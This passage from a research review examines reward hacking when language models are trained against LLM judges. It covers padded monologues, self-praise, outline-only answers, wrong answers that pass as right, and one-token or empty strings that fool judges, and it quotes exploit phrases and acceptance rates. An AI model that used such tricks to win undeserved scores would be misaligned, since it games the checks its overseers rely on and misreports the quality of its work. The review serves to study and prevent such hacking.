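Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) saw severe length inflation in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* even though they used Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next line of an everyday conversation, where people normally reply in a sentence or two. The judge, an untrained copy of the same model, compared each reply with what the person in the dataset had said. It gave one score for similar meaning and another for including all the relevant information.

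The total reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy reasoned before replying, and to about 1.4 when it did not. Meanwhile, the policy began to write long monologues full of tangential worries, repeated reassurances and unnecessary questions. It sometimes put several possible replies in parentheses, so that one of them might match. Two human annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons, and neither judge-trained version won any.

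The completeness score works like a rubric with only positive criteria, since extra material can't make a reply less complete. The score for similar meaning should have penalized the monologues, but the small judge evidently didn't lower it enough. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had considered too expensive to use in training. When the researchers added a length term to the reward, the policy learned other hacks.

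This is a clear case of inflation because the task has a natural length and people rejected the results. Answers to legal and medical questions have no such obvious limit.

### A run in which the cause remains open

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. Each run used one of several prompted judges, and the answers got longer with every judge. The mean length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both. The training program cut answers off at 5,000 tokens, and by the end of training between 35% and 96% of answers reached that limit, depending on the run. In the financial run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share rose from 9% to 96%.

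Because the growth occurred with every judge, an unusual preference in one of them can't be the main explanation. The judges could share a preference for length, but the runs also had the same rubrics and reward setup and no effective KL penalty. The researchers decline to call the growth hacking, since their data can't separate useful elaboration from an incentive to be verbose or from exploitation of the judge. They ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. (One of the study's medical runs went the other way and collapsed into near-empty answers.)

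Their caution seems right. Three gold judges generally scored the trained policies higher than the untrained model, which is some evidence of real improvement. But the gold judges used the same kind of rubric as the training judges, so they would also tend to reward answers that covered more points but were less clear. When 96% of answers reach the length limit, the average length can barely rise, and we can't tell how long the answers would otherwise have become. The limit also cut off many of the graded answers before they ended.

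### Separating padding from useful detail

Comparing answers of similar length from before and after training, as Singhal and colleagues did, shows whether the policy has improved in any way other than writing more. But a successful run can leave few such answers to compare. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so the researchers added runs with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers much shorter. Even then, only 15% of the WebGPT gain was not due to length. On PRBench the overlap would probably be poor too, because the average answer ended up close to the length limit.

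Another drawback of matching is that it discards a real improvement along with the padding when a question needs a long answer and the policy has learned to write one. A gold judge can assess the whole answer instead, but it should work without the training rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models judge the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against its starting model, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

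The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show both elaboration and padding. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The judges' instructions probably influenced the overall quality rating, because they asked for a separate conciseness rating and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who wanted exhaustive coverage might weigh the same answers differently, though the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

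Truncation tests can show whether the extra text is useful. Soumik shortened complete answers to check whether judges detected the loss, and a researcher could do the same with a trained policy's answers. If a gold judge rates an answer just as highly after half of it is removed, that half was probably padding. If the rating falls, the removed text contributed something the judge rewards. It would be better to remove passages from different parts of the answer than to cut only the end, where conclusions and warnings often appear. The gold judge also needs to be tested on expanded answers like Soumik's, because a judge that rewards length for its own sake would lower its rating after every cut.

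## Which habits of format and wording raise the score without better answers?

Besides length, judges have mistakenly rewarded policies for headings and bullet points, compliments, claims about their own quality, outlines of answers they never write, and neat solutions that are wrong. Good answers can share some of these features, so a researcher has to show that the extra credit is undeserved, either by comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers or by changing the presentation but not the substance.

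### One anomalous run out of 16

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, did both after coming across a case by accident while testing reward mixtures for models that should decline to answer unanswerable questions. Su trained each of four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) with GRPO on four mixtures, for 16 runs in total. One mixture contained only maths problems with an automatic checker. Another contained only HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several articles. The other two combined both with questions that test abstention. GPT-4o judged the HotpotQA answers, and a response earned 1 if it was graded correct and 0 otherwise.

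Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, scores stayed flat for about 400 steps and then rose sharply over the next few hundred. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su never used in training. Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught the model nearly all of the SimpleQA answers.

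Su then searched the final policy's responses to a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. About 40 of the 47 accepted responses lacked it. Of the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3%, and 8.0% contained the reference answer, so the test detected no knowledge gained from training. Word matching is crude, because a response can mention the right name but reject it, or give the right answer in other words. Such errors are unlikely to account for 40 responses.

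The 31.3% was measured on the fixed set at the end of training, while the 95% comes from the curve recorded during the run. Su calls the fixed set the cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the large difference. We therefore can't use the word matching to determine how many answers were right when the curve was at 95%.

To test whether the judge was inconsistent, Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The acceptance rate on SimpleQA stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, and at least 95% of individual responses got the same grade every time. The error was therefore bias rather than noise, and a developer who checked the judge by repeating the grading would have found it stable despite that bias.

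On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Su tested the effect of such formatting by having GPT-4o add structure to existing responses without changing the answers, then regrading them. Su repeated the rewriting with a second OpenAI model for some of the policies.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Accepted as written (%) | After GPT-4o's rewrite (%) | After the second model's rewrite (%) |
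|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Maths only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | – |
| Mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| **HotpotQA only** | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| **HotpotQA only** | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

GPT-4o's rewrite raised the other policies' acceptance rates by 7 to 13 points. The hacking policy's rate rose 10 points on SimpleQA and fell 4 on HotpotQA, and it fell slightly on both after the second model's rewrite. Su concludes that the hacking policy's style was already close to the best one for this judge. That may be right, but the 10-point gain is evidence against it, and with 150 questions the 4-point loss is only six responses.

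Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA, it raised the untrained model's score by about 12 points, while the hacking policy was 26 points ahead. The invented context may account for some of the difference, since it made wrong answers look supported. The rewriting models may also have silently corrected a few answers. Su didn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer.

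Su later replaced the judge's prompt, which was OpenAI's long SimpleQA grading prompt, with worked examples and rules on typos, hedging and numerical tolerance. The new prompt has five lines and tells the judge only to check whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one. Su also turned off random sampling in the judge and did not see the problem again in many later runs.

This is weak evidence for short prompts. Only 12 of the 16 original runs used GPT-4o's verdicts on HotpotQA as a reward, and 11 of those showed no hacking under the long prompt. If the true rate of hacking was one in 12, 12 further runs would all be free of hacking about 35% of the time by luck, and it would take 35 such runs to bring that probability below 5%. Su doesn't give the number of later runs or report repeating the anomalous one with the old prompt.

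In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters found a style that won undeserved approval from a much larger model, even though that model had the correct answer. That run proves such reward hacking is possible, but it doesn't establish how often it happens, or whether the small model, the training questions or chance made this run different from the other 15.

### Praise for the question and for the answer

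Compliments and self-praise turned up early in rubric-based training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is well above the size limit for a small policy. In the first stages, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in answers with abnormally high rewards and wrote a filter against these two.

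Huang and colleagues gave a reward of zero to any answer that showed either of two habits. The first was opening with a compliment to the user, such as "This is a great question." The second was praising the answer within the answer, for example in a closing note that the response is well structured and comprehensive. The researchers report that their defences against hacking stopped sudden spikes in the reward and allowed longer training. They don't report how common the two habits were or how many points each one earned.

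A 35-billion-parameter model developed a similar habit in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). It had to predict what a terminal, a website or other software would return after a user's action, and a judge scored each prediction on five qualities. The model began inserting remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. A policy can learn to do this from the rewards without seeing the judge's prompt.

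Developers of much larger models have also guarded against these habits. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters (*Kimi K2*, 2025), and the rubrics used to train it on subjective tasks rule out initial praise and justification, according to DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company. The ban doesn't prove that the model had these habits.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on science questions, using Qwen3-32B as a prompted judge. In the run that went wrong, the policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics, and then went through reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentions of the rubric or assurances about their own correctness, structure or length.

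One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's response described the order in which it presented the steps, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A policy that had been prepared differently wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of about 0.57 per flagged response. Some of that fall could be because the new prompt was stricter in general. The comparison run's score barely moved, but only 1.7% of its responses had been flagged, so it can't settle this. Still, the example above leaves little doubt that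 the original judge accepted claims in place of content.

The false claims also interfered with learning. In 41.2% of the groups, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses to a question, so the rubric scores gave GRPO no training signal.

Self-praise is also one of the biases Wang and colleagues deliberately built into a judge. Liu and colleagues saw policies trained against reasoning judges combine self-praise with made-up rules.

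### Outlines, names and templates

A policy can also describe the content of an answer without supplying it. In a second run, Wang, Shi and colleagues asked the larger model for complete answers and dropped the instruction to maximize the score. Reinforcement learning then led the policy to write instructions for writing an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to "discuss the performance implications", and the judge gave this response 30 points out of 30.

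By step 896, 42.6% of the responses had at least five bullet points that began with an instruction of this kind. Regrading cut the run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The detection rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, so 42.6% is only a rough measure of the habit. But an outline is an obvious way to exploit a rubric, because it can mention every topic in the rubric and so look like an answer that covers them.

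Naming something specific can be enough, even in an otherwise genuine answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a test on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The researchers made one small edit at a time and recorded the change in a rubric reward:

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
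| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |

The paraphrase roughly indicates the background variation, so only the first edit clearly changed the reward. An answer could score about 6 points higher after losing its most important recommendation and gaining an unexplained medical term.

Policies trained on this reward behaved accordingly. In response to one emergency, a policy wrote 2,165 characters before advising a call to 911. Shortening answers by 42% didn't make them more appropriate by physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the only problem.

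Once a policy has found a layout that scores well, training puts little pressure on it to vary that layout, because the judge scores each answer without seeing the earlier ones. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a Qwen model that generated process models settled on one minimal structure and used it for every input. That structure did score well on the stated quality measures. The fault lay in the objective, which gave no credit for fitting the structure to the input.

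Rewarding variety directly may not help if a judge has to measure it. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a policy rewarded for solving maths problems by different approaches, with a Qwen model as the judge of diversity. During one run, diversity fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to a GPT model not used in training. This isn't a clean example of a rising score, since both measures fell. But the Qwen judge missed about half of the decline, apparently because the policy had learned to vary its solutions in ways that only this judge counted as different.

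### Wrong answers that look right

A judge without the correct answer can also accept a wrong solution that uses none of these tricks, if it finds the solution convincing. The clearest case is Zhou's experiments on school arithmetic, in which the share of answers the judge accepted rose to 94% while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The same model wrote four answers to each question and then judged them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made accepted answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The model's accuracy stayed low because it had to answer in a fixed format that discouraged reasoning.

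The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

where a is the accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Since f can't be more than 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy there is room for a gap of 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the policy wrote out its reasoning and started at 84% accuracy, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 9.

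Training increased f from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers that passed became shorter on average and had a clean structure with faulty arithmetic, so neither padding nor decoration explains the increase. Judges that were not used in training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers, with acceptance rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer in a control experiment, the gap stayed almost constant and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

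Zhou repeated the procedure using Gemma-3-12B, which is somewhat larger than a small policy, as both policy and judge. The five runs differed only in random seed. Zhou tested each run on 256 questions and, for three of the runs, also had a separate Qwen3-4B judge grade the answers.

| Seed | Approval by the Gemma judge (%) | Exact-match accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted by the Qwen judge (%) |
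|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 → 81.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 34.5 → 61.7 |
| 1 | 65.6 → 86.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 34.5 → 63.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 → 59.8 | 24.2 → 23.0 | 34.5 → 31.0 |
| 3 | 65.2 → 81.6 | 24.2 → 25.4 | – |
| 4 | 65.2 → 64.1 | 24.2 → 24.2 | – |

Approval rose sharply in three of the five runs, but accuracy stayed near 24% in all of them. Answers also got longer in the three hacked runs, unlike the Qwen policy's accepted errors, so length is an unreliable sign of this kind of hacking. The two clean runs also affect how to interpret Su's result. If chance alone can decide whether a policy starts to exploit its judge, a single anomalous run may have no special cause, and a single clean run is poor evidence that a judge is safe.

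### Why solving the problem first helps

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the arithmetic problems when it worked them out itself, but as the judge it accepted 91% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain. The judge could still see the policy's answer from the start, and it accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

The acceptance rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write its own answer before making any comparison. In a stricter version, the judge couldn't see the policy's answer until it had finished its own, and it accepted the policy's answer only if the two final answers matched. That judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

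When the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's response and then compares only the final answers, headings, self-praise and plausible working can't raise the score. A wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was 7% here. GPT-4o in Su's run already had the correct answer, but it read the whole response before deciding whether the final answers matched, so the presentation could sway its verdict.

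Blind solving also worked as a training reward. Across three runs with the Qwen policy, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, approval stayed within one question of true accuracy for seeds 0, 1 and 2. Seed 2 had shown no reward hacking under the ordinary judge either, so only seeds 0 and 1 test whether blind solving prevents it. The blind solver could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so extra reasoning may explain some of the difference in the Gemma experiment.

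Blind solving requires a judge that can do the task. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each coding problem and compared their approval of the chosen programs with hidden test results. Committing to its own solution before judging reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 points, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. Blind solving also requires a final answer that a program can match. Two good replies to a medical question may share hardly a sentence, so a judge of answer quality can't use the method in this form.

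## Why do some runs collapse into empty or one-line answers?

Some policies end up answering every question with a few words or nothing at all. The clearest cases come from answer-checking judges. These judges return only yes or no, so a long correct solution earns no more reward than a short one. If the judge also accepts a string that contains no answer, the policy can get the reward without attempting the question.

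If a policy solves 20% of the questions and the judge grades its real attempts perfectly, those attempts earn an average reward of 0.2. An empty phrase that the judge accepts on 67% of questions earns 0.67 on average. If the policy could solve 80% of the questions, real attempts would earn more than the phrase. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judge errors a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The empty phrase is an especially easy error to trigger because the same few words work on most questions.

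Several things favour the shortest string the judge accepts, even though the judge gives no bonus for brevity. A policy is more likely to produce a particular short string by chance than a particular long one. Standard GRPO divides by length, so it reinforces each token of a successful short answer more strongly. Extra text can also contain a wrong answer for the judge to detect.

Long strings can also fool a judge. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a rule-based checker and a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which graded only the answers that the checker had rejected. The policy began to output single symbols or long gibberish. When the judge was the original model, without the researchers' fine-tuning, the policy did not exploit it. A string's success also depends on how often the starting policy writes it,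 which a later section covers.

A collapsed policy is unlikely to recover by itself. It no longer writes real solutions, so training has none to reinforce. Under GRPO, when all eight answers in a group are the same phrase, the judge usually gives them the same verdict, and a group with equal rewards produces no update.

### A collapse under a 72-billion-parameter judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset, and had prompted Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether each response's final answer matched a reference answer. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, so this kind of collapse isn't limited to GRPO.

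During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The researchers then tested the trained policy on about 5,000 new questions. In 94% of its responses, it wrote only a two-word heading that introduced some reasoning. In another 5%, it wrote only one of a dozen similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses, although it had ten times as many parameters as the policy and was given the correct answer.

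The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and a rough calculation shows why that was too weak. If a policy always writes the same string, its KL divergence from the starting model is

KL = ln(1/p)

where p is the probability that the starting model would have written that string. Even if p were one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 and the penalty 0.14, while a string that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 0.9. (The run also rescaled its rewards, so the real trade-off was somewhat different.)

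Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report a similar failure in *AdvJudge-Zero*, with a different setup. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against Qwen3-30B-A3B, ten times on each of two sets of maths problems. Empty answers made up 88% of the unmodified judge's false positives.

### How often judges accepted empty strings in 2025

After the failed run, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges without a policy. They replaced the whole response with one of ten strings, each a blank, a punctuation mark, or a phrase that normally opens a solution. The prompt told the judge to answer no if the solution was unclear or incomplete, so every yes was an error. The table first shows how often seven general-purpose models accepted the heading from the failed run on two of the five test sets, then gives their results for all ten strings on all five sets.

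| Judge | Heading, general questions (%) | Heading, MATH (%) | Average for all strings and sets (%) | Highest single rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0 | 88.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.8 | 89.3 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 87.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
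| OpenAI o1 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A single figure from this table can mislead. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the heading on only 0.5% of the general questions, but it accepted a blank response on 57.7% of MATH problems. A developer would have to test a judge with more than one string, on the kind of question used in training.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the problem either. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Normal responses nearly always contain an attempt at an answer, so such a check barely tests how the judge grades responses without one.

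These rates do not predict how often a training run will collapse, because a policy first has to produce such a string by itself.

### Why would a judge accept an answer with nothing in it?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. If the judge's solution is right, the two match and the judge accepts the response. The researchers had noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet occasionally did this.

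They tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This fits the explanation well, at least for maths. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must have led the judge to accept empty responses there.

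Asking the judge to reason before its verdict had no consistent effect. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while Llama 3 8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The rise would be expected if reasoning gives the judge more room to solve the problem, but the fall would not.

This is consistent with Zhou's results on blind solving, where an empty response would fail because it has no final answer to match. Having the judge solve the problem helps only if its verdict still depends on what the policy wrote.

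### Are newer judges harder to fool?

Lyu and colleagues audited two open models released in 2026, using 471 maths problems and one string from each of their 14 families, which included punctuation, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and fake instructions to the grader. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the reasoning heading on 1.5% of the problems (seven of them), a one-word verdict on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems and no other string on more than 3.2%.

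These figures can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the wording of the prompt strongly affects the acceptance rate. With Lyu and colleagues' prompt, which leaves out the question, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted the heading on 86% of problems. Zhao and colleagues measured 24% for the same model on MATH, and 12% after they removed the question. The two sets of problems differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A developer who edits the prompt therefore needs to repeat the test.

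The audit does allow a fairer comparison between old and new models, since these three received the same prompt:

| Judge | Reasoning heading (%) | Lone opening brace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 86 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 3.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 1.5 | 0 |

Both newer models had largely stopped accepting the heading, but one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted the brace more often than before. Anyone who tested it only with the heading, the best-known string from 2025, would have concluded that it was safe.

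Qwen3.8-27B's result is encouraging but limited. The acceptance rate for one string can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points, so the model may have weaknesses that testing one string per family would miss. Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against the model because they calculated that the policy would receive too few false rewards to learn an exploit. The audit covered only open models, so it has no comparable figures for the newer commercial judges.

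### A collapse under a rubric

Collapse also happens outside answer checking. The medical run by Plesner and colleagues that ended in near-empty answers used HealthBench rubrics. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the prompted judge was the open model LFM2-24B. The average response fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

An accurate judge would have discouraged this collapse. In these rubrics, an answer gains points for meeting positive criteria and loses points for faults, so an empty answer should score about zero. The untrained policy's reported scores imply an average of about 0.42 from the three gold judges on questions of the kind used in training. After training, the policy scored 0.03.

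LFM2-24B agreed with the gold judges on only about half of the yes-or-no verdicts, roughly what guessing would achieve. Training against nine of the other ten judges paired with this policy raised its score on hard questions above the starting level. The exception, Qwen3-8B, shows that poor overall agreement is not the only warning sign. It agreed with the gold judges on more than three-quarters of verdicts, but the policies trained against it scored below their starting models at all three sizes tested.

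Plesner and colleagues do not establish why the run collapsed. The judge, LFM2-24B, may have scored empty answers at least as highly as real ones, in which case the policy exploited the judge. Alternatively, the rewards may have been so close to random that they pushed the policy in arbitrary directions until it stopped producing usable text, which would be a failed run but not reward hacking. The judge's scores for the one-token answers would help distinguish these explanations, since only exploitation requires those scores to be high. Plesner and colleagues also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so chance may have played a part.

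### Answers that shrink for other reasons

Rubrics that mostly reward content encourage longer answers, as the ankle example showed. A reward that concentrates on avoiding errors can have the opposite effect. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical literature and answer patients' questions. A checker split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the retrieved evidence. The reward for matching a reference answer was then multiplied by

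1 + (sum of sₖ × pₖ) / K

where K is the number of claims and pₖ is the checker's confidence in its verdict on claim k. The score sₖ is 1 if the evidence supports the claim, 0 if it is neutral and −1.5 if it contradicts the claim.

If the checker is fully confident, an answer with three supported claims and one contradicted claim gets a multiplier of 1 + (3 − 1.5)/4 = 1.375. If the policy keeps only one of the supported claims, the multiplier rises to 2. Deleting the other three claims, two of which were supported, therefore increases the reward by 45%, as long as the match with the reference answer doesn't suffer.

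With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the policy learned to write very short answers. One patient asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, and the policy replied with a single sentence of 85 characters. The checker found one claim and marked it as supported. A policy trained with a different checker, which rated nearly every claim neutral and so had little influence on the reward, answered the same question in 394 characters.

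The hacking continued after the researchers added countermeasures against short answers. The policy next avoided searching for evidence, and when the researchers blocked that too, it began to answer in languages other than English, which the checker's English-only prompt could not handle properly. Unlike the lone symbols and headings, the 85-character reply did address the question, and the checker's verdict on its one claim may well have been right. The problem was averaging over claims, which did not penalize the policy for leaving out useful information.

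Text can shrink even when the reward doesn't involve a judge. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model had to explain its reasoning and then give a true-or-false label, and the reward depended only on whether the label was correct. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some no longer contained anything of substance. The paper calls this reward hacking. By the definition used here, it counts only if the developers wanted the explanation as well as the label, because the reward measured the label correctly and ignored the rest.

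## How do the training curves look when hacking sets in?

In a typical hacked run, the proxy reward and a gold judge's score both rise at first. The gold score then peaks and declines, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers have to compare the two to detect hacking when the policy keeps writing long, fluent answers, whereas they can spot a collapse into empty answers by reading a few responses.

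### The pattern under learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the policy's answers.

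They found that the policy's gain in gold score roughly follows the formula

gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the formula also describes the curve over time (except near the start, where it doesn't hold). The constant α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β sets how quickly exploitation of the reward model eats into that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, and nothing is left of it by the time d reaches 12.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later.

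The peak also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the useful amount of KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data increases it only slightly. A prompted judge has no such training comparisons, so the result gives no stopping point for the runs below.

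### An 8-billion-parameter policy against GPT-4o-mini

Yang and colleagues found similarly shaped training curves with a prompted judge and rubrics. In their baseline runs, which didn't use the paper's proposed remedy, they trained Qwen3-8B for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to questions outside the training set. The medical policy answered 1,000 questions from the hard part of HealthBench, and the science policy answered 368 from the ResearchQA benchmark. The rubrics for these questions shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

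In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers rose to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 points to as much as 44. The gold score fell much further in the science run, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to roughly 46% at step 600.

The medical score fell by only about three points, in a single run. That decline is measured from the highest of some 30 measurements, which chance usually inflates a little, so the real decline may be smaller. The 22-point fall in science is too large to be explained by chance. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit, so some of the fall may come from answers being cut off.

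When the two judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the one that accepted the criterion. At step 600, it accepted 89.5% of the science criteria and Sonnet accepted 46.0%. Only GPT-4o-mini accepted 43.4% of all criteria, and only Sonnet accepted 0.1%.

### What a divergence can establish

If GPT-4o-mini is a generous grader and Sonnet a harsh one, but each judge's bias stays constant, any change in real quality moves both curves by the same amount, so a 30-point gap stays at 30 points. If one judge also uses a wider scale, its curve is steeper but still moves in the same direction as the other. So when the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, at least one judge's bias must have changed as the policy's answers changed. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and look only at whether the curves diverge.

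Random error in its simplest form can't produce the fall in the gold score either. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals real quality plus independent noise. If the noise varies as much as quality does, answers that score 10 points above average are on average 5 points better, and the other 5 points are noise. Selecting for high proxy scores then widens the gap between the two curves, but the gold score still rises. A falling gold score therefore suggests something other than this kind of noise, such as a bias that grows as the policy learns to exploit it.

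The comparison can't identify which judge's bias changed. If Sonnet marked down heavily templated answers even when their content was as good as before, the gold score would fall as the policy wrote more of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that divergence alone can't rule this out, so they rely on the criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited and on the answers themselves, which had become formulaic. The science result seems safe, because it is hard to argue that Sonnet merely dislikes the style of placeholder lists. The decline in the medical run is small enough that a modest shift in Sonnet's grading could explain it.

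Hacking can also occur without the curves diverging. If the policy finds a style that fools both judges, both curves rise, as they did in Liu and colleagues' runs where reasoning judges supplied the reward. Both curves can also rise if the judges correctly apply the same incomplete rubric.

### How much of the new credit is false?

Mahmoud and colleagues looked more closely at what a policy learns between one check and the next. In two of their main runs, Qwen2.5-7B trained against GPT-4o-mini, one run on medical questions and the other on science. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the policy's answers to 300 test questions and listed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

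exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

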